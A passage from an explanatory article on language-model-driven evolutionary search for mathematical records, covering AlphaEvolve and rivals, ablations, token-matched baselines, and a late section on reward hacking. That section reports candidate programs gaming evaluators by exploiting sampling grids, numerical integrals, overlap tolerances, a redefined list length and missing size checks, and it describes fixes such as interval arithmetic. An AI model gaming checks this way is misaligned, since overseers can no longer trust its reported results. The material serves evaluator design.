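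| Exponent comparing the numbers of differences and sums in a set | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

The grid result is for the same problem on which Ellenberg's version of FunSearch reached 96 points. Charton and colleagues had found 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve reached 112 in a few days, after Georgiev and colleagues told it that the best sets were probably almost symmetric, with most points near the edge.

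The last row concerns sequences with discrepancy 2, in which the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never add up to more than 2 or less than −2, whatever the step d and wherever the sum stops. AlphaEvolve reached only 200 terms without help, and 380 after a hint to try sequences in which the term at position mn is usually the product of the terms at m and n. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

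On another problem, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the team gave it a hint. A *difference basis* for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6. The aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n, which is 16/6 ≈ 2.667 in this example. The previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390 after the team supplied code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction.

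Georgiev and colleagues also searched for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs and Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices, and found none. These failures are hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true, or they may have counterexamples that are too large or too strange for the search to find.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

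AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the *kissing number* in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number in n dimensions is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions it is known to be at most 868. In two dimensions it is six, which is how many pennies fit around another penny so that they all touch it (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Isaac Newton correctly believed that it was 12 in three dimensions, while David Gregory thought that a 13th ball might fit, and the proof came only in 1953. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

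If the balls have radius 1, the outer centres must be at distance 2 from the central one and at least 2 from each other. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of balls and had AlphaEvolve search for positions. For each pair of outer centres a distance d < 2 apart, the evaluator added a penalty of 2 − d. Six evenly spaced pennies have a total penalty of 0. With seven, neighbouring centres are about 1.74 apart, so the total penalty for the seven neighbouring pairs is about 1.85.

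Rounding usually prevents the computed penalty from reaching exactly 0, so the team accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and then proved that an exact arrangement existed. One way to prove this is to find points around the centre such that no two are closer together than the distance from the centre to the farthest point. In the triangle that any two of these points form with the centre, the side between the two points is at least as long as each of the other two sides, so the angle at the centre is at least 60°. That leaves enough room for a ball in each of the two directions. If the points have whole-number coordinates, a computer can compare the squared distances without rounding.

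In 2022, the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions to 592 by searching only among highly symmetric arrangements. The bound had stood at 582 for about 40 years. AlphaEvolve then raised it to 593. In HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, published after AlphaEvolve's result, Ganzhinov called the bound "still quite weak" and predicted that it could go well beyond 600.

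It passed 600 in April 2026. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) introduces a website where AI agents work on open problems, see each other's best solutions and discuss them. On 8 April, one agent submitted an arrangement that was much better than earlier ones but whose balls overlapped slightly. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*, describe what followed:

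1. Another agent replaced the score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise, which cut the overlap penalty from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.
2. Most of the inner products, which determine the angles between the balls, were now very close to whole numbers. The agent made them exact, which gave a valid arrangement of 594 balls.
3. The organisers had agents extend the method, and they reached 600 fairly easily. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 balls shared the same 496.
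4. This regular core suggested searching a larger family of algebraic constructions, which led to 604 balls by 11 April.

As of May 2026, 604 was the best known lower bound. The agents made much of this progress by recognising an exact structure behind the decimal values, so lowering the penalty alone would not have been enough. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) found room for an 841st ball in 12 dimensions and came close to fitting 842. Two balls just touch when the inner product of their directions is 0.5. The largest inner product among the 842 was 0.5009, so some of the balls overlap and the bound stays at 841.

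### A distribution with a low peak

Suppose you draw two random numbers independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2 and add them. The problem is to find how evenly the sum can be spread, measured by the peak of its density, the curve that shows how likely different values are. The sum lies in an interval of length 1 and the area under the curve is 1, so the peak can't be lower than 1.

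If every number in the interval is equally likely, the density of the sum is a triangle with a peak of 2. Favouring numbers near one end can lower the peak. With f(x) = 1/√(2x + ½) on the interval from −¼ to ¼, the density of the sum stays at π/2 ≈ 1.571 over the left half of its range and then falls. Mathematicians once conjectured that no distribution could give a lower peak.

The constant in the inequality problem mentioned earlier is the lowest possible peak. Before AlphaEvolve, it was known to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992. This is an *autocorrelation* problem because it combines a function with a copy of itself. It is also related to the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A search can use step functions, which are constant on each of many short intervals. A function with only ten steps can have a peak below π/2.

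| Source of the distribution | Peak |
|---|---|
| Explicit formula | 1.5708 |
| Numerical search by people | 1.50992 |
| AlphaEvolve, first result | 1.5053 |
| AlphaEvolve, after advice on an optimisation method | 1.5032 |
| TTT-Discover, another AI search system | 1.5028629 |
| Agents on EinsteinArena | 1.5028609 |

AlphaEvolve closed about 3% of the gap between the known bounds, and the later systems added about 0.15 percentage points. The best step functions are highly irregular, so they don't suggest a formula that anyone could prove optimal. Georgiev and colleagues spent only a few dollars on calls to a cheap language model to find one that beat the earlier human record.

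Searches made much more progress on a related constant, which measures how closely the density of the sum can resemble a flat block. The constant is at most 1, and the earlier lower bound was 0.8892. AlphaEvolve raised the bound to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. The mathematicians Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. AlphaEvolve also arrived at gradient methods, and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. Agents on EinsteinArena have since reached 0.9626, which closes about two thirds of the gap between the earlier bound and 1. It is still unknown whether the constant is less than 1.

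AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on the constant in Paul Erdős's *minimum overlap problem* from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that, when every number in one group is subtracted from every number in the other, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. The constant is that minimum count divided by n, for large n, and is at least 0.379005. AlphaEvolve closed only about 0.15% of the gap between the two bounds. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the AI system SimpleTES later lowered the upper bound to 0.380868, which brings the total to about 3%.

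### Kakeya sets, and a proof by three AI systems

The constructions described so far each settle one case or improve one constant, but for *Kakeya sets*, AlphaEvolve found a rule that works for infinitely many sizes.

A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. The nine-point plane from the cap set problem has four directions, each with three parallel lines. Any seven of the nine points form a Kakeya set, because the two missing points lie on at most two of the three lines in each direction. Six points are never enough, because three points are then missing, and a direction keeps a complete line only if two of them share a line in that direction. Three points make only three pairs, and each pair shares a line in only one direction, so at least one of the four directions has no complete line.

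The general problem replaces 3 with a prime p and the plane with a space of d dimensions, which has pᵈ points. Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the whole space, over many large primes. For three dimensions and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

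points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms plus an error that could grow in proportion to p. The improvement is therefore negligible compared with the size of the set when p is large.

To prove that the rule always works, the team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google AI system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean.

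The full sequence worked only because the three-dimensional proof was long but elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the team checked the proof by hand. It also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand. The four-dimensional construction is identical to an earlier one except in a three-dimensional part of the space, although the team hadn't given AlphaEvolve the paper describing the earlier construction. The team thinks people could have found the new version by trial and error, but only with a lot of time.

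*Nikodym sets* required more human work. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set must contain all of some line through that point, except possibly the point itself. Mathematicians expect such sets to contain nearly the whole space, so the question is how many points they can leave out. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers got a better construction by replacing these with simpler surfaces and adding a random choice. In three dimensions it leaves out about 2.44 p² ln p points when p is large, more than any earlier construction that works for all primes. Tao developed the proof in a separate paper.

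### What is a small improvement worth?

Davis used the kissing number to question the value of AlphaEvolve's results. Raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 reduced the gap between the known bounds from 276 to 275, or by 0.36%. He conceded that smaller gains have sometimes excited mathematicians, and that he isn't one. But he found the human work behind 592 more interesting, because it came from a study of symmetry that also improved the bounds in 10 and 14 dimensions. He thought such methods were more likely to lead to further results than AlphaEvolve's "mathematically more arbitrary approach".

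Other work on kissing numbers supports this. Cohn and Li (2024) improved on constructions that come from a highly symmetric arrangement in 24 dimensions, raising the lower bounds in dimensions 17 to 21 by 256 to 2,048 balls, or roughly 3% to 12%. *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* (2026) then raised the bound in dimension 19 by another 256. The author used ChatGPT while exploring proof strategies but verified the mathematics independently.

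Many of AlphaEvolve's records also fell quickly. Bianchi and colleagues list 15 problems on EinsteinArena, and agents had set new records on 11 of them by May 2026. Some of these gains are tiny. For 21 circles in a rectangle, the sum of the radii rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains on a similar packing problem mostly depend on how much computing people are willing to use. Gains this small are still correct results, but they are unlikely to teach anyone much about packing circles.

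People have also improved on AlphaEvolve's results. One problem concerns how many more differences than sums two sets of whole numbers can produce. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the relevant exponent from 1.1447 to 1.1584, using a set of 54,265 numbers. Mathematicians soon raised the bound to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original human construction.

The best answer to Davis comes from cases where a construction led to a theorem. On the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, AlphaEvolve improved one bound only in the eighth decimal place. The team then ran it on hundreds of versions of the problem and saw that its solutions resembled bell curves. This suggested a general construction, which Tao used to prove how the constant behaves across a family of versions.

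AlphaEvolve also helped researchers find a mistake in their own reasoning. An inequality by de Bruin and Sharma compares the roots of a polynomial with the points where its derivative is zero. The researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made the inequality true, and asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out all the others. It couldn't rule out some of them, and the researchers then realised that they had overlooked the effect of the requirement that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which the mathematician Tang later proved.

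A search can be useful even when it sets no record. In a May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues, Tao said that mathematicians working on optimisation problems can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, or check their guesses about which objects are extreme. He said this improves their intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find.

The update also reports better lower bounds for *Ramsey numbers*, but gives no figures. The Ramsey number R(3, 3) is the smallest number of vertices for which every graph contains either a triangle or three vertices with no edges between them. A ring of five vertices contains neither, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. A single graph can prove a lower bound for a larger Ramsey number in the same way. The update also says that AlphaEvolve has helped solve some of the problems Erdős posed, but doesn't specify which ones or how much AlphaEvolve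 contributed.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but had been missed because the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long to work out. The Kakeya constructions fit this description well, since they resemble earlier ones and improve only the smaller terms. For problems that need deep new insights, Georgiev and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve "likely not the right tool".

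They also suggest using such systems to sort problems by difficulty, and labelling those the systems fail to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard". The label would depend partly on who ran the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt, and one piece of advice nearly doubled the length of its discrepancy sequence.

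## How much of the result is due to evolutionary search?

An arrangement of 593 balls proves its bound however it was found, but a record score doesn't show how much evolutionary search contributed. The score may have risen because the language model came up with a new algorithm, adjusted a few constants, or recalled a method from its training data. It may also have risen because an expert gave a useful hint, or because the run used more computing power than earlier attempts.

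Several of these can apply at once. For example, OpenEvolve's switch to a numerical optimiser for packing 26 circles was a real change of method, but the optimiser was standard and the prompt had included a hint about it.

### Removing one part at a time

An *ablation* reruns a system with one part removed. Novikov and colleagues did this for AlphaEvolve's search for matrix multiplication schemes, with five reduced versions:

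- **No evolution.** The model gets the same initial program every time.
- **No context.** The prompt contains no background on the problem.
- **No prompt evolution.** The instructions in the prompt stay fixed.
- **No full-file evolution.** Only the function that measures how far a scheme is from correct can change.
- **Small model only.** One small language model writes all the edits.

For kissing numbers, the AlphaEvolve paper tested the removal of only two components, evolution and the context in the prompt. Averaged over three runs, every reduced version did worse than the full system on the same computing budget.

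The version of AlphaEvolve without evolution is a weak baseline because it has to make every improvement in a single edit to a basic program, while AlphaEvolve's program for matrix multiplication took 15 successive mutations. The ablation therefore shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not that AlphaEvolve needs its elaborate database for choosing which programs to build on.

### More computing and better models

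Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with different amounts of computing power on the autocorrelation problem, the search for a distribution whose sum has a low peak. With 20 parallel threads, AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record much sooner than with 2, but it made more calls to the language model in total.

They also compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token (a short piece of text) and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model took about twice as many calls to beat the record, but the total came to only a few dollars, roughly a tenth of the expensive model's price if the calls were of similar length. On Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in cheap models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

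Beating this record therefore didn't require a top model or much computing. We can't tell from this experiment whether it required evolutionary search, because both models were used within the same one.

### What a hint is worth

One sentence in the prompt made a large difference in an AlphaEvolve experiment on Nikodym sets. The problem was to leave out as many points as possible from a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only q log q points, up to a constant factor. For q = 101² = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000.

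Georgiev and colleagues then ran the experiment again, telling AlphaEvolve that the better size was possible but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that left out the full amount.

The paper doesn't explain why the hint helped. The exponent may have been a clue, because if q = p², then q^(3/2) = p³, which suggests building the set from the smaller number system with p elements. The published construction may also have been in the model's training data, and the hint may have helped the model retrieve it. Either way, the evaluator and search method were the same both times, so the improvement came from the hint.

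For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues also put their own ideas into the initial program, and then got better multiplication schemes.

Hints in a prompt can distort comparisons between systems. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles, which gives the best known score, suggests larger circles near the centre and names suitable optimisation methods. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, compared with one of three with a prompt that contained little beyond the problem itself, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. The default prompt slightly lowered the scores of two simpler methods. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes they had seen their system make.

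### What changes during a run

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four open frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. The runs covered 16 tasks, made up of six mathematical problems and ten contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Each run had 100 iterations. The recordings, called EvoTrace, contain over 10,000 programs with their prompts, parents and scores. A companion package, EvoReplay, can rerun a step of a recorded search with changes.

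A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common was tuning constants. Three less common types were more likely to raise the score:

- **Adding or removing an outside library.** The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high as for other edits.
- **Making the code more efficient.** The odds were 1.6 times as high.
- **Replacing a core part of the algorithm.** The odds were also about 1.6 times as high.

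The figure for libraries is the least certain because it is based on 104 edits and libraries were the only edit type for which the model's labels failed a check against a human's. Tuning was more useful than this list suggests, since it was 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

Most edits did not contribute to the final program, which was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. About 30% of added lines restored something that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted, typically five iterations before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, edits changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back again twice. The paper describes the restored lines as identical, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that came back with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing,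 so exact restorations make up less than 30% of added lines.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were luck. For each of 36 breakthrough programs, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original, and typically scored 76% as high. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76% figure compares total scores, not improvements over the parent program. If the parent already scored 80% as high as the breakthrough, a new program at 76% would be worse than the parent.

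To separate the effect of new algorithms from that of tuning, the team took programs from the middle of runs and changed only their constants. For example, if a program moves circles at random by steps that shrink over time, the first step size and the rate of shrinking can change, but the rule stays the same. A language model chose up to eight constants per program, and a standard optimiser tried 24 settings. This improved 22 of 36 programs. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score of the entire run, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest gain was on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. One run ended with a score of 0.521, but tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

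On mathematical problems, a simple optimiser could often make the same improvements as the later part of an evolutionary run, with fewer evaluations. This doesn't show that tuning could replace the early part, because evolution produced the programs being tuned.

In the programming contests, some of the gains disappeared on new test cases, a problem known as overfitting. The search used public tests, and the team later scored 30 of the results on AtCoder's private tests. Both scores improved in nine cases, and in nine others the public score rose but the private score fell, although only three of these losses exceeded 200 rating points. On one contest, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, though both had improved on the public ones.

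### Simple methods on the same budget

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that have no islands and don't favour high-scoring programs. *Random sampling* gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully, along with their scores. The process restarts from scratch after ten batches.

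The comparison used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models with the same prompts, which gave few hints. AlphaEvolve's results are included only for reference, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak (autocorrelation) | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
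| Flat block (autocorrelation) | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
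| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve beat both on the flat-block problem, minimum overlap and packing 26 circles. AlphaEvolve had the best result on five problems. On the kissing number problem, none of the $20 searches came close to the 592 balls people had already reached.

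ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the runs were expensive, so luck may have affected individual results. Poor setup is a less likely explanation, because Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and the system's lead author helped with the runs. In a separate test on ten programming contests, with 50 programs per method, each of the simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

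In one case, how people stated the problem mattered more than which method they chose. The uncertainty inequality limits how soon a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mix of waves, can both permanently stop being negative. AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a formula with four terms. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding problems. All three methods they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

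### Counting tokens instead of programs

An evolutionary search includes earlier programs in its prompts, so each new program takes more tokens to generate. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Evolution used about six times as many tokens per program as independent sampling, so a comparison with equal numbers of programs gives sampling about a sixth of the token budget.

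A repeat of the comparison gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens and excluded programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators. Evolution then led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling led slightly in one. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23–28%. Repeated edits to a good program kept improving it on that problem, while a fresh attempt was almost as good on the other tasks.

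A lead of a few percent can still matter. On circle packing, evolution led by 1–4%, or up to about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, while AlphaEvolve beat the previous record by only 0.0018. Oved and colleagues also used up their sample budget while evolution was still improving and sampling had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for evolution in writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method ran ten times, with 64 programs per run. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. The comparison matched the number of programs but not the number of tokens, so evolution may have used more tokens.

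Building on earlier programs may help even without keeping a population of them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a simpler alternative to evolution, which is to repeatedly sample edits to the best program found so far. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that keeps one current best program and makes one model call per iteration. For $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings.

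*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested a different kind of loop, in which an agent states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code and compares the outcome with the prediction. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. Smith fixed the test plan in advance. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat independent samples from the same model, and the full version did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. A minimal loop, which showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt, did best.

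Smith concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what the model learned in training. But similar scores don't show where an idea came from, so the test better supports the narrower claim that the extra steps weren't worthwhile on this task.

Rankings of evolutionary methods also depend on how many times each one runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the same three methods on planning cheap data transfers between cloud data centres. EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each kept the best of 40. Many papers report only one to three runs, and some include no simple method for comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None had been compared with a random search on the same budget, so their results can't show how much evolution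 contributed.

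## How do programs score well without solving the problem?

When Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling, they had to exclude programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators. Such reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, because a search keeps whatever scores well. If a wrong answer scores higher than every right one, a long enough search will tend to find it.

### Gaps between the test points

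Suppose a candidate is a function that must never be negative for x between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = (x − 0.22)(x − 0.28)

passes. At 0.2 both factors are negative and at 0.3 both are positive, so f is 0.0016 at each. But at 0.25 it is 0.03 × (−0.03) = −0.0009. A finer grid would catch this function but not others like it. For example, (x − 0.252)(x − 0.258) passes at every multiple of 0.01 and is negative at 0.255.

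*Interval arithmetic* closes the gap by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, the first factor is between −0.02 and 0.08 and the second is between −0.08 and 0.02. Their product must be between −0.0064 and 0.0016. Because this range includes negative numbers, the evaluator can't accept the function yet, so it splits the range of x into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation.

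| x between | f(x) between | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.0216 and 0.0616 | never negative here |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.0064 and 0.0016 | undecided |
| 0.24 and 0.26 | −0.0016 and −0.0004 | always negative here |

The last row proves that the function fails. To allow for rounding errors, the computer rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up.

Interval arithmetic can't settle every case. The function x² − 0.5x + 0.0625 is never negative, but it equals zero at x = 0.25, and interval arithmetic gives a lower limit slightly below zero on any range around that point. A short proof settles this case, because the function equals (x − 0.25)² and a square is never negative. The same algebra turns f into (x − 0.25)² − 0.0009, so its lowest value is exactly −0.0009.

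Georgiev and colleagues ran into this kind of gap on the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve. They let it propose any function, and the evaluator estimated an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The researchers would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. If you multiply such a function by a shifted copy of itself and integrate, the result changes linearly as the shift goes from one multiple of the step width to the next, so the evaluator can find its highest and lowest values by checking a finite list of shifts.

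They made a related mistake when studying how few triangles a graph can have for a given share of possible edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's share of possible triangles against its share of possible edges, joined the points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath, where smaller was better. The true minimum is a curve that bulges upwards in places, and a straight line across a bulge passes through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

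The team fixed this by using two known facts about the curve: it never falls as the share of edges grows, and its slope is at most 3. Each point therefore limits how high the curve can be to its left and right. The new score was the area under all these limits, which can't be smaller than the area under the true curve. With this score, the search converged on the right curve.

### Circles that overlap slightly

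Computers store most decimals only approximately, so an evaluator that tolerates no error can reject a packing whose circles are meant to touch. Many evaluators therefore accept tiny overlaps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that for the 26-circle problem, OpenEvolve's evaluator allows errors of up to 10⁻⁶ and ShinkaEvolve's up to 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap.

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a program could add half that amount to each of the 26 radii and raise the score by 0.000013 without improving the arrangement. That is much less than the gap of about 0.00012 between the AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve records. But it is about 100 times the latest gain for 21 circles in a rectangle, so under such a tolerance a gain that small would not show that the arrangement had improved. Shrinking all the circles slightly makes an approximate packing valid but lowers the score slightly.

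*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026) removes the tolerance. It gives each circle's position and radius to 50 decimal places and treats them as exact fractions. A program then uses whole-number arithmetic to check 429 inequalities, with four for each circle to keep it inside the square and one for each of the 325 pairs to prevent overlap. It compares squared distances to avoid square roots. The radii add up to 2.635983085, to nine decimal places. *ThetaEvolve* quotes 2.635983283 for ShinkaEvolve, which is 0.0000002 higher, a difference small enough that ShinkaEvolve's tolerance could explain it.

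### A study of 11 mathematicians

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied how 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used AlphaEvolve over three months. Some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, they chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and together they created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers logged the experiments, followed the participants' discussions in a shared channel and interviewed them after three to four weeks of use.

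The team describes reward hacking as a frequent failure, though it doesn't say how many experiments were affected. One participant reported a candidate program that had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, which Python allows. If the evaluator scores a set of points by the length of the list, a candidate could return five points in a list defined to have a length of 1,000. The evaluator can block this by copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them.

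An evaluator can also lack a length check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. The evaluator accepted whatever list of items a program returned, even if it exceeded the limit. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and ran the tests again. In another run, they discarded the final program as a second hack and reported an earlier one instead.

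AlphaEvolve's interface includes a *critique agent*, a language model that checks each experiment's setup for known kinds of reward hack before the search starts. The AlphaEvolve team had collected these from earlier experiments and described them in the agent's prompt. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the agent caught common problems, but new hacks still appeared during the searches. They say they have little evidence of how much their tools helped.

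Participants often learned what they wanted by seeing a wrong answer score well. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A high-scoring wrong answer revealed a requirement missing from the evaluator, so the participant added it and started again. One typical participant ran many short experiments, gradually changing the setup, before starting runs that lasted several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*.

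Participants mostly checked for wrong answers by looking at the constructed objects and pictures of them, because the programs could be over 1,000 lines long. The error in the triangle problem was found because the score beat a proven optimum. Open problems have no known optimum to compare with, so a false record can look just like a real discovery.

The study has no comparison group, and Google DeepMind staff studied their own product. The participants also faced no strict limits on computing. People who pay for each run might be less willing to learn from failed ones.

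### Partial credit and its loopholes

A score that counts only complete solutions gives a search no guidance until it finds one. One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other. Two of them touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. An evaluator could count the touching pairs, but nearly every random arrangement would score 0, and moving two axes from 2.5 apart to 2.1 apart would not change that. The team instead asked AlphaEvolve to minimise the sum of

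(2 − distance)²

over all pairs. The same move then reduces that pair's contribution from 0.25 to 0.01. Changing a score to guide the search like this is called *score shaping*.

AlphaEvolve could exploit rounding errors in the new score. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies these errors. To keep AlphaEvolve from doing this with nearly parallel cylinders, the team required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

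For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible, and similar methods could turn AlphaEvolve's arrangement into a proof. For eight cylinders, the sum never fell below 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible but doesn't prove it. A rough count also suggests this, because eight cylinders have 28 pairs that must touch but only 26 adjustable numbers, while seven have 21 pairs and 22 adjustable numbers.

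One participant in the user study tried to cut all the edges of an object with as few *hyperplanes* (the equivalent of planes in higher dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution and removed one hyperplane after a hint, but then made no further progress. A member of the AlphaEvolve team attributed this to the score, which didn't show whether a new idea was heading in the right direction. The participant proposed partial scores, so that 5.1 would mean a solution with six hyperplanes that was close to needing only five. The team member suggested favoring solutions in which five hyperplanes cut almost all the edges over those in which six cut equal shares.

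Cutting the edges of an ordinary cube with planes shows how partial credit can work. The cube has 12 edges, and a plane halfway between two opposite faces cuts four of them. Suppose a candidate loses 1 point for each plane it uses and 2 points for each edge it misses. With no planes, it scores −24. Adding one such plane in each of the three directions raises the score to −17, then −10, and finally −3, with every edge cut. If only complete solutions counted, the first two planes would not improve the score.

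As with the score for triangle-free graphs, the penalty has to be large enough. If it were only 0.1 points per missed edge, using no planes would score −1.2 and beat the complete solution.

The participant also warned that cutting 99% of the edges may be a very different problem from cutting all of them. A high penalty ranks complete solutions first, but the search may still spend its time on near-solutions that it can't complete. The team member favoured a high penalty anyway, because the search could still move through incomplete solutions.

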